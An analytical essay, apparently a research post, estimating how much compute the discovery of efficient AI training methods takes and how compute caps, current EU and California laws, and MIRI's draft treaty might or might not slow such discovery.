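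The first version, Disco57, came from a search on 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections of games that the search had not used. Oh and colleagues then added those collections to the search, which produced Disco103, and tested both rules on three other games that neither search had used. On several benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or matched the best human-written ones. They also worked for agents with more parameters and more training data than any in the search.

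The project page includes no figure for search compute, so the exact discovery ratio can't be calculated from it, but the method makes a high ratio likely. If each of several hundred agents learned for as long as an agent normally does, one generation would use several hundred times as much compute as training one agent with the finished rule.

Oh and colleagues also found that the rule improved as they used more games, more varied games and more total experience, so a smaller search would still have found a rule, but a worse one. This matters for brain-like AGI because DiscoRL is the closest example here of software finding a rule for learning without imitation.

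### Agents that edit training code

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small project in which an AI agent improves the code that trains a language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes on a single GPU, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). A person can leave it running overnight and read the log in the morning.

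Karpathy reported that an AI agent ran about 700 experiments in two days, 20 of which led to improvements (Fortune, 2026). The agent worked on a 12-layer model, and its changes also improved a 24-layer one, according to Blockchain News. The changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Most were adjustments to existing parts, such as a wider attention window, different AdamW settings and a new weight decay schedule.

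This two-day run may have used more than one GPU, since 700 five-minute experiments would take one GPU 58 hours. Garry's List reports that in another run, on eight H100s, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes. The final training run takes eight H100s 1.80 hours, or 14.4 GPU-hours, so a two-day search has a discovery ratio of 3.3 if it used one H100 and 27 if it used eight. Each later training run saves 1.8 GPU-hours, so the total savings would match the compute used in the search after 27 runs in the first case and 218 in the second.

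The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a longer record of the same kind of work. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100s. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) classifies all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by where their ideas came from. The records cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and new inventions a factor of 1.6.

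The inventions included the optimizer Muon, which was found in small training runs and remained useful in large ones. Developers of much larger models later adopted it.

AI agents share credit for four of the records. METR rates their ideas as shallow or moderate, but it rates many recent human records the same way, and four records are too few for a comparison. One agent discovered that a setting in the software had had no effect for months. The teams didn't report the failed attempts or the agents' compute, although an automated search could have supplied both.

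In work this small, human labor costs far more than experiments. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% of speed on NanoGPT costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. At $2 per GPU-hour, one record-length run costs about 38 cents, so $2,500 would pay for more than 6,000 runs. METR proposed measuring agents by the budget at which people start to make further improvements more cheaply than agents do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the first results for agents underwhelming, but notes that the newest models might do better.

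### Models that need fewer experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how well AI systems choose experiments. It uses eight new research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training text, training language models and making models resist harmful prompts. The system under test designs experiments and interprets the results. To separate research judgment from programming skill, a second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100. Each attempt gets at most 40 H100-hours of computing and 120 hours in total.

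Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to plan or interpret experiments. For each task, they compared the models with the best human attempt:

$$m = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

The score $s$ is the lower of the two final scores, and each $C$ is the experimental compute needed to reach it. If the expert takes 40 H100-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, $m$ is 2.

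Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, got 0.03. Among the leading models, $m$ has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, so recent models reach a good result much faster than earlier ones did. Their final scores relative to the experts have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

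In the earlier example of 1,000 tests at 1% of full size, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would cut the discovery ratio from 10 to 4.3 and the time on ten H100s from 8 months to about 3.5. If efficiency kept doubling every three months for another year, both figures would fall by a further factor of 16.

That extrapolation goes well beyond what the tasks test. TasteVal gives the model a problem and a quick, reliable way to score answers, whereas the developer of a new method has to choose the problem and often doesn't know how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also run one experiment at a time on a single H100, so a score of 2 means half the time on the same chip and doesn't imply that half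 as many chips would be enough.

The models didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to sort 540 final submissions by originality. Most were standard recipes with tuned settings or new combinations of published parts. A few changed a part substantially, but none contained a part without precedent. Jaffe and Sherburn also found no inventions among about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything on these tasks either, and 72% of their submissions combined published parts. A search limited to 40 GPU-hours may favor known methods, so this result can't show whether AI systems would invent a new learning algorithm if they had to.

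The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation, a skill that matters for discovery. The strongest of them used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, which would produce false discoveries in a long search.

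### The compute of the AI researcher

TasteVal's 40-hour limit covers only the experiments, and the model can generate any amount of text between them. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including H100 time at $2.50 an hour. If the attempt used its full 40 hours, the experiments cost $100 and the AI models cost $182, enough to rent an H100 for about 73 more hours.

Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours of experiments to match 40 hours of the expert's. Adding the compute used to run the AI models, estimated from their price, brings the total to the equivalent of 49 hours. This conversion is crude because the price includes profit, and the experts' attempts used the AI coding agent too. Still, the saving in total compute could be small even though the saving in experiments was large. The model cost far less in dollars, since an average human attempt cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

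Developers can also spend more compute on running the agent to reduce the compute needed for experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to write down predictions and decide in advance which results would make it abandon an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experiments, at 53% more total cost, but the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a larger test of this kind, which would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and experimental compute, with AI as a cheaper substitute for human labor.

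The AI researcher also had to be trained, and developers spread that compute over everything the model does. With this included, discovery compute becomes

$$C_{\text{discovery}} = C_{\text{experiments}} + C_{\text{inference}} + a\,C_{\text{AI training}}$$

where inference means running the finished AI model and $a$ is the share of its training that belongs to this discovery. Suppose an AI model with 100 billion active parameters searches for a brain-like method, using 1,000 tests and a million tokens for each. Processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. The table assumes that training the AI model took as much compute as GPT-4, less than the leading models of 2026 probably needed.

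| Part of discovery compute | In final runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tests at 1% of full size, with TasteVal's 2.3-fold saving | 4.3 |
| Inference, 1 billion tokens | 0.01 |
| AI training, shared among 10,000 similar projects | 0.1 |
| AI training, all counted toward this discovery | 1,000 |

Inference looks much smaller here than in TasteVal, partly because each test is larger than a whole TasteVal attempt but doesn't necessarily require longer thinking. It also looks smaller because chips generating text usually reach only a small fraction of their rated speed, so counting FLOP understates the hardware in use.

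The last figure should be 0.1 or 1,000 depending on what it is meant to measure. 0.1 is a reasonable estimate of the project's fair share of the compute that people used, because thousands of other projects benefited from the same model. But if only a model of that size could have found the method, the compute needed is the full 1,000, because the discovery required all of the model's training, however many projects shared it. Discovering a method that trains on ten GPUs could then require one of the largest training runs in the world.

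Companies already use AI for research on a large scale. OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day of human work, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Smaller teams can rent similar models without owning the chips that trained them. A startup with ten GPUs might therefore run all its experiments on its own machines, even though most of the compute behind its discovery was used in another company's data centers.

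## What limits on compute could do to discovery

A startup that rents AI models to plan its research and runs the experiments on ten GPUs would be difficult to regulate. A government could limit the size of any single training run, the number of computing operations a developer uses in a month or a year, the number of chips it has, or the research it may do, and these limits would affect very different experiments.

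Suppose the startup is looking for a method whose final run takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, Byrnes's figure for a brain-like AGI. It runs 2,000 tests at 1% of full size and 80 at full size. These experiments use 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so its discovery ratio is 100. The table assumes chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

| Rule | Example | Effect on the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single runs | No run above 10^24 FLOP | None, because its largest run is 50 times smaller |
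| FLOP cap over a period | 10^21 FLOP a month | A full-size run takes 20 months and the whole search 167 years |
| Hardware cap | Eight H100s | A full-size run takes 73 days and the whole search 20 years |
| Research restriction | No work on more efficient general-purpose training | Every experiment is illegal, whatever its size |

The monthly figure, an example from Barnett's 2025 study, is very strict, since a single H100 at 40% utilization does about 10^21 FLOP in a month. A government could enforce such a cap by rationing time on central cloud machines, or by requiring chips that count their own operations. A hardware cap would require a register of chips and a way to check each one's location. A research restriction would not require tracking chips, but officials would have to find out what people are working on.

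A compute threshold for single training runs would still let a large company search for an algorithm that needs little compute to train with. By the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's chips, at 30% utilization, could have done about 1,000 training runs a day at 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, far below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

### What current laws count

The European Union and California both use compute to decide which models their laws cover, but neither limits how much compute a developer may use. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as a "systemic risk" by default if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The provider must then notify the Commission, assess the model's risks and protect it against theft and attack.

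Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts at its first large pre-training run, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. On that reading, earlier ablations and small test models are not part of the model. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, 2025).

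California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for training a model. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the same model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which doesn't list experiments on other models. The law applies to a developer as soon as it starts a training run of that size, and it puts heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. These duties are mainly to publish safety plans and reports. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the approach "very light-touch". New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

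Byrnes's final run uses 1/500 of the compute at the EU threshold and 1/5,000 of the compute at California's. Even if regulators also counted the startup's experiments, the total would be only a fifth of the EU threshold.

Regulators will have many larger models to examine. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. The forecast covers only models that developers release. They assume that 60% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 70% in 2027 and 2028, goes to other uses, such as serving customers and running experiments.

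Two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, proposed a different kind of rule in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, as Reason reported that November. A ban based on traits could cover a very small training run, but officials could enforce it only if they knew about the run.

### MIRI's draft agreement

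The most detailed proposal for strict limits comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty combines thresholds, a limit on unmonitored hardware and restrictions on research.

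Training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took, would be illegal. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility.

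Byrnes's final run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could approve only whitelisted techniques. A new method would not be on the whitelist, and the inspectors would treat it as evidence of illegal research. But the developer could do the run without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Two years is a long time for a run with today's methods, but the same unmonitored machines could finish Byrnes's run in 15 days.

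Unlike the California law, the draft counts a large hyperparameter search as a training run. A search of 64 runs, each 1% the size of Byrnes's final run, would use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in total, so it would need approval. If inspectors counted the runs separately, each would use about one-fiftieth of the limit. The definition doesn't specify how large a search must be to count, so a developer might avoid needing approval by splitting one search into several.

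The limit on unmonitored clusters also caps their memory at 1,280 gigabytes. If Cannell is right that a brain-like system needs 100 terabytes, no unmonitored cluster could hold one. If 100 gigabytes is enough, as Byrnes thinks, an unmonitored cluster could hold a dozen.

Scher and colleagues don't expect limits on compute to work by themselves. Better methods keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs, and a single discovery like the Transformer can produce roughly two years of progress at once. They also think a different kind of AI would probably need far less compute, and concede that the agreement they propose "would not be robust" to it.

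Scher and colleagues would therefore ban conducting, funding, teaching or publishing research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general-purpose AI. The ban could later cover brain-inspired AI. To enforce it, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

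### A search under a hardware cap

The time a search takes under a hardware cap depends on the work to be done and the speed of the machines:

$$T = \frac{R\,C_{\text{final}}}{m\,n\,p\,u}$$

Here $R$ is the discovery ratio, $C_{\text{final}}$ is the compute of the final run, $m$ is the number of groups that share their results, $n$ is the number of chips per group, $p$ is the rated speed of a chip and $u$ is the utilization. An H100 is rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, eight H100s do about 10^23 FLOP a year, enough for five final runs of the size Byrnes gives.

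| Who searches | Discovery ratio of 10 | Discovery ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One group with eight H100s | 2 years | 20 years |
| Twenty such groups that share everything | 37 days | 1 year |
| One laboratory with 1,000 H100s | 6 days | 58 days |

These times leave out the final run, which takes another 73 days on eight H100s. They also assume that every experiment fits in the memory of one group's machines, that nobody gets faster chips and that the researchers always know what to try next. The last assumption is the least realistic for the large laboratory, which would have to plan and interpret more than 30 experiments a day to finish the startup's 2,080 in two months.

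The next table starts from the 20-year search by one group and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Length of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery ratio | 0.18 to 2,000 | 13 days to 400 years |
| Groups that share results | 1 to 100 | 20 years to 73 days |
| Final run | 2 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 20 to 300 years |
| Utilization | 10% to 50% | 80 to 16 years |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit to 8-bit | 20 to 10 years |

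The effect of the cap depends most on the discovery ratio, which nobody knows for a brain-like method. The low value, 0.18, comes from the experiments DeepSeek published for five of its methods, and at that ratio the cap would hardly delay the discovery. The high value is 2,000, from Strubell's project on grammar, and it would mean that the cap stops any single group from making the discovery.

The number of groups comes next, but perfect sharing is too generous an assumption. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a fraction $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, $m$ groups need

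$$T_m = T_1\left(s + \frac{1-s}{m}\right)$$

where $T_1$ is the time for one group. With $s$ at 10%, twenty groups would need 2.9 years instead of one, and no number of groups could finish in under two. Groups would also repeat each other's failed experiments, because researchers seldom publish failures.

The size of the final run could matter more than it appears to from the table. If Greenblatt is right, the first brain-like AGI will be an inefficient version that takes about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That run would take 3,000 years on eight H100s. A hardware cap at that level would rule out the inefficient version, and researchers would have to find the efficient one without seeing the inefficient one work.

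### Ways around a cap

A cap on the chips each group may use does not cap the whole field. If every group publishes its results, their combined search can use far more chips than any one group is allowed. To keep the search to the pace of a single group, a government would have to stop the others from working on the problem or from sharing what they find.

Many chips are already outside any government's control. The laboratory in the example needs 1,000 H100s for two months, and the lowest estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025 is about 300 times that number. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centers with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cluster big enough to do the 20-year search in two months might therefore escape notice. Barnett concludes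 that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries probably already have enough hardware for the experiments.

A group can do more experiments under a hardware cap by running its chips for longer. In five years, eight H100s can do experiments that use as much compute as 25 final training runs. That is enough if discovery takes 10 times the compute of a final run, but not if it takes 100 times. How long a government can keep the cap in place therefore matters as much as how strict it is. A FLOP cap that resets every month also lets experiments add up over time, but a group that has used up its allowance can't run more until the next reset.

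Choosing experiments better has the same effect as having more chips. The 2.3-fold saving that TasteVal measured for the best AI model would shorten the 20-year search to 8.7 years. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing AI models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. TasteVal's results weaken that reason. A ban on restricted research would make it illegal to use AI models for such a search, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to monitor what people ask the models to do. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

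Finally, a company with permission to operate a large data center might discover the method, and a limit on everyone else's hardware would not prevent this. The method could then spread through a publication, a leak or an employee who changes jobs. A threshold alone would not prevent such a discovery. The MIRI draft tries to prevent it with continuous monitoring of what the chips in large data centers are doing.

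### Why a cap can't undo a discovery

Once somebody publishes the method, other groups can skip the search and do only the final run, perhaps with some tuning. If a group does two full-size tuning runs before the final one, the three runs would take about seven months on eight H100s, compared with more than 20 years to discover the method and train with it.

A cap that could delay the discovery by decades would delay its use by only months once the algorithm was known. To slow the second group as well, a government would need a much lower cap. To make the final run take ten years, it would have to limit every group to about a sixth of an H100, or less than two of the gaming GPUs in Byrnes's estimate.

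The delay can still be valuable, since governments and safety researchers could use the time, but it may make the discovery more abrupt. Forethought points out that a scale-dependent method can have more impact if researchers find it later. A method that gives a threefold gain at today's scale might give a hundredfold gain in a later, larger run. If a government allowed larger runs again after years of restricting them, researchers might find several such methods in quick succession.

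For a brain-like method, which according to Byrnes needs no large training run, this would matter less and chip prices would matter more. If compute per dollar keeps improving about 1.3-fold a year, a ten-year delay would make both the search and the final training run about 14 times cheaper for anyone no longer under a cap.

### Whether a cap needs a ban on research

Barnett thinks only very tight caps would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal frameworks. His main evidence is that even a strict cap would have allowed a large share of the methods in his catalogue. But if the compute used to develop new methods keeps growing, he thinks a cap of about 10^24 FLOP or 1,000 H100s might slow progress by 2028.

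Forethought is more optimistic about a firm limit on the size of training runs. Scher and colleagues justify their research ban partly by the 3× yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. If much of that fall came from methods that help more in larger runs, it would slow once runs stopped growing, and there would be less need to restrict research.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP with today's methods. Training would have to become 100 times more efficient before someone could produce the same model with 10^22 FLOP, an amount for which MIRI's draft requires no approval. If efficiency doubles every 7 months, as it did while training runs were growing, that would take just under four years. If it doubles every 13 months, as Forethought calculates for a fixed amount of compute, it would take about seven years, or longer if nobody makes another discovery as large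 as the Transformer.

Barnett and Forethought could both be right, because Barnett counts how many methods researchers could have developed under a compute cap, while Forethought considers how much those methods would help under one. Under a strict cap, researchers could still have invented the Transformer with a few GPUs, but they would have gained much less from it.

Forethought's argument is weaker for brain-like AGI. If the final training run takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the method can show its full advantage far below a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A firm limit on large runs might therefore hold back LLMs for years without affecting a new kind of AI. The evidence for Forethought's argument also comes mostly from text prediction.

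Forethought is pessimistic about policies that let compute grow while governments try to slow algorithmic progress. One such proposal, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035. Larger runs would make even a poor version of a scale-dependent method stand out, and would make entirely new methods worthwhile. Researchers would then have more to find and need less skill to find it.

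Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate research on toy models that the idea isn't worth discussing. Once the algorithm is discovered, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence, so knowing where all the large data centers are and what they are running would help only slightly.

Scher and colleagues' best answer to this is that few people can do the research. But they count people who could contribute to frontier AI, whereas Byrnes expects the discovery to come from an obscure field that includes people closer to neuroscience. Officials who interviewed former employees of the leading AI companies might miss that field entirely.

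A ban on publication could work better than a ban on experiments. Officials can't watch every GPU, but they can see what appears in journals and on public websites, and most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the worked example, twenty groups finish in one year if they share everything, but each would need 20 years if they shared nothing. Byrnes's account depends on researchers publishing their toy models. Secret groups could continue, but each would have to do much more of the search alone.

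In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these five are continued algorithmic progress and new kinds of AI that need much less compute. Losing control of existing chips is only "difficult" to reverse, because governments might still find the chips, whereas they can't make people forget a method.

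He concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. He says these restrictions could fail if researchers moved to countries that don't cooperate, or if governments refused to let inspectors into their classified programs. If AI systems can do the research, interviewing human researchers will achieve much less.

*The Closing Window* doesn't recommend such restrictions now. Barnett wants governments to prepare by locating existing chips, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip production in few places and making companies report their AI's abilities. Most of these measures concern large clusters, which a ten-GPU startup doesn't need. But Barnett also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would affect the startup directly. A cloud company could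 add up all the compute a customer uses over several years, including on failed experiments, and this would make a FLOP cap much easier to enforce.

### Costs to other research

Strict caps would also stop research that has nothing to do with superintelligence. Under Barnett's example cap of 10^21 FLOP a month, the experiments in the original Transformer paper would have used 4% of one month's allowance. But the 13 training runs behind HRM-Text would have taken 13 months, and the study that produced the Step Law for learning rates would have taken 11 to 53 years. That study helps other developers avoid tuning runs, so a cap could block research that reduces the need for compute.

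The MIRI thresholds would be less disruptive for small projects, because training below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The draft also allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Its research restrictions would be more disruptive. A university could not teach or publish work on making general-purpose training much more efficient, and a company doing a medium-sized run would have to show its code and data to inspectors from a rival country. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but defend it as necessary here. Barnett also acknowledges that slower progress would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks.

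Caps on compute could also backfire by pushing researchers toward methods that need little of it. One reader of Byrnes's work argued that regulation would make AGI arrive sooner because companies that couldn't build larger models would have to innovate. Barnett considers this shift plausible, though the evidence from AI companies' record is mixed.

Whether a cap would speed up the search for methods that can train on a small cluster depends on how much total research compute it removes. Suppose 5% of research compute now goes to that search. If a cap removes 90% of all research compute, the search's share has to rise above 50% before it gets more compute than it had before. A shift that large is possible but would be surprising. A threshold on single runs removes no research compute, so even a small shift in effort would give the search more compute than it has now.
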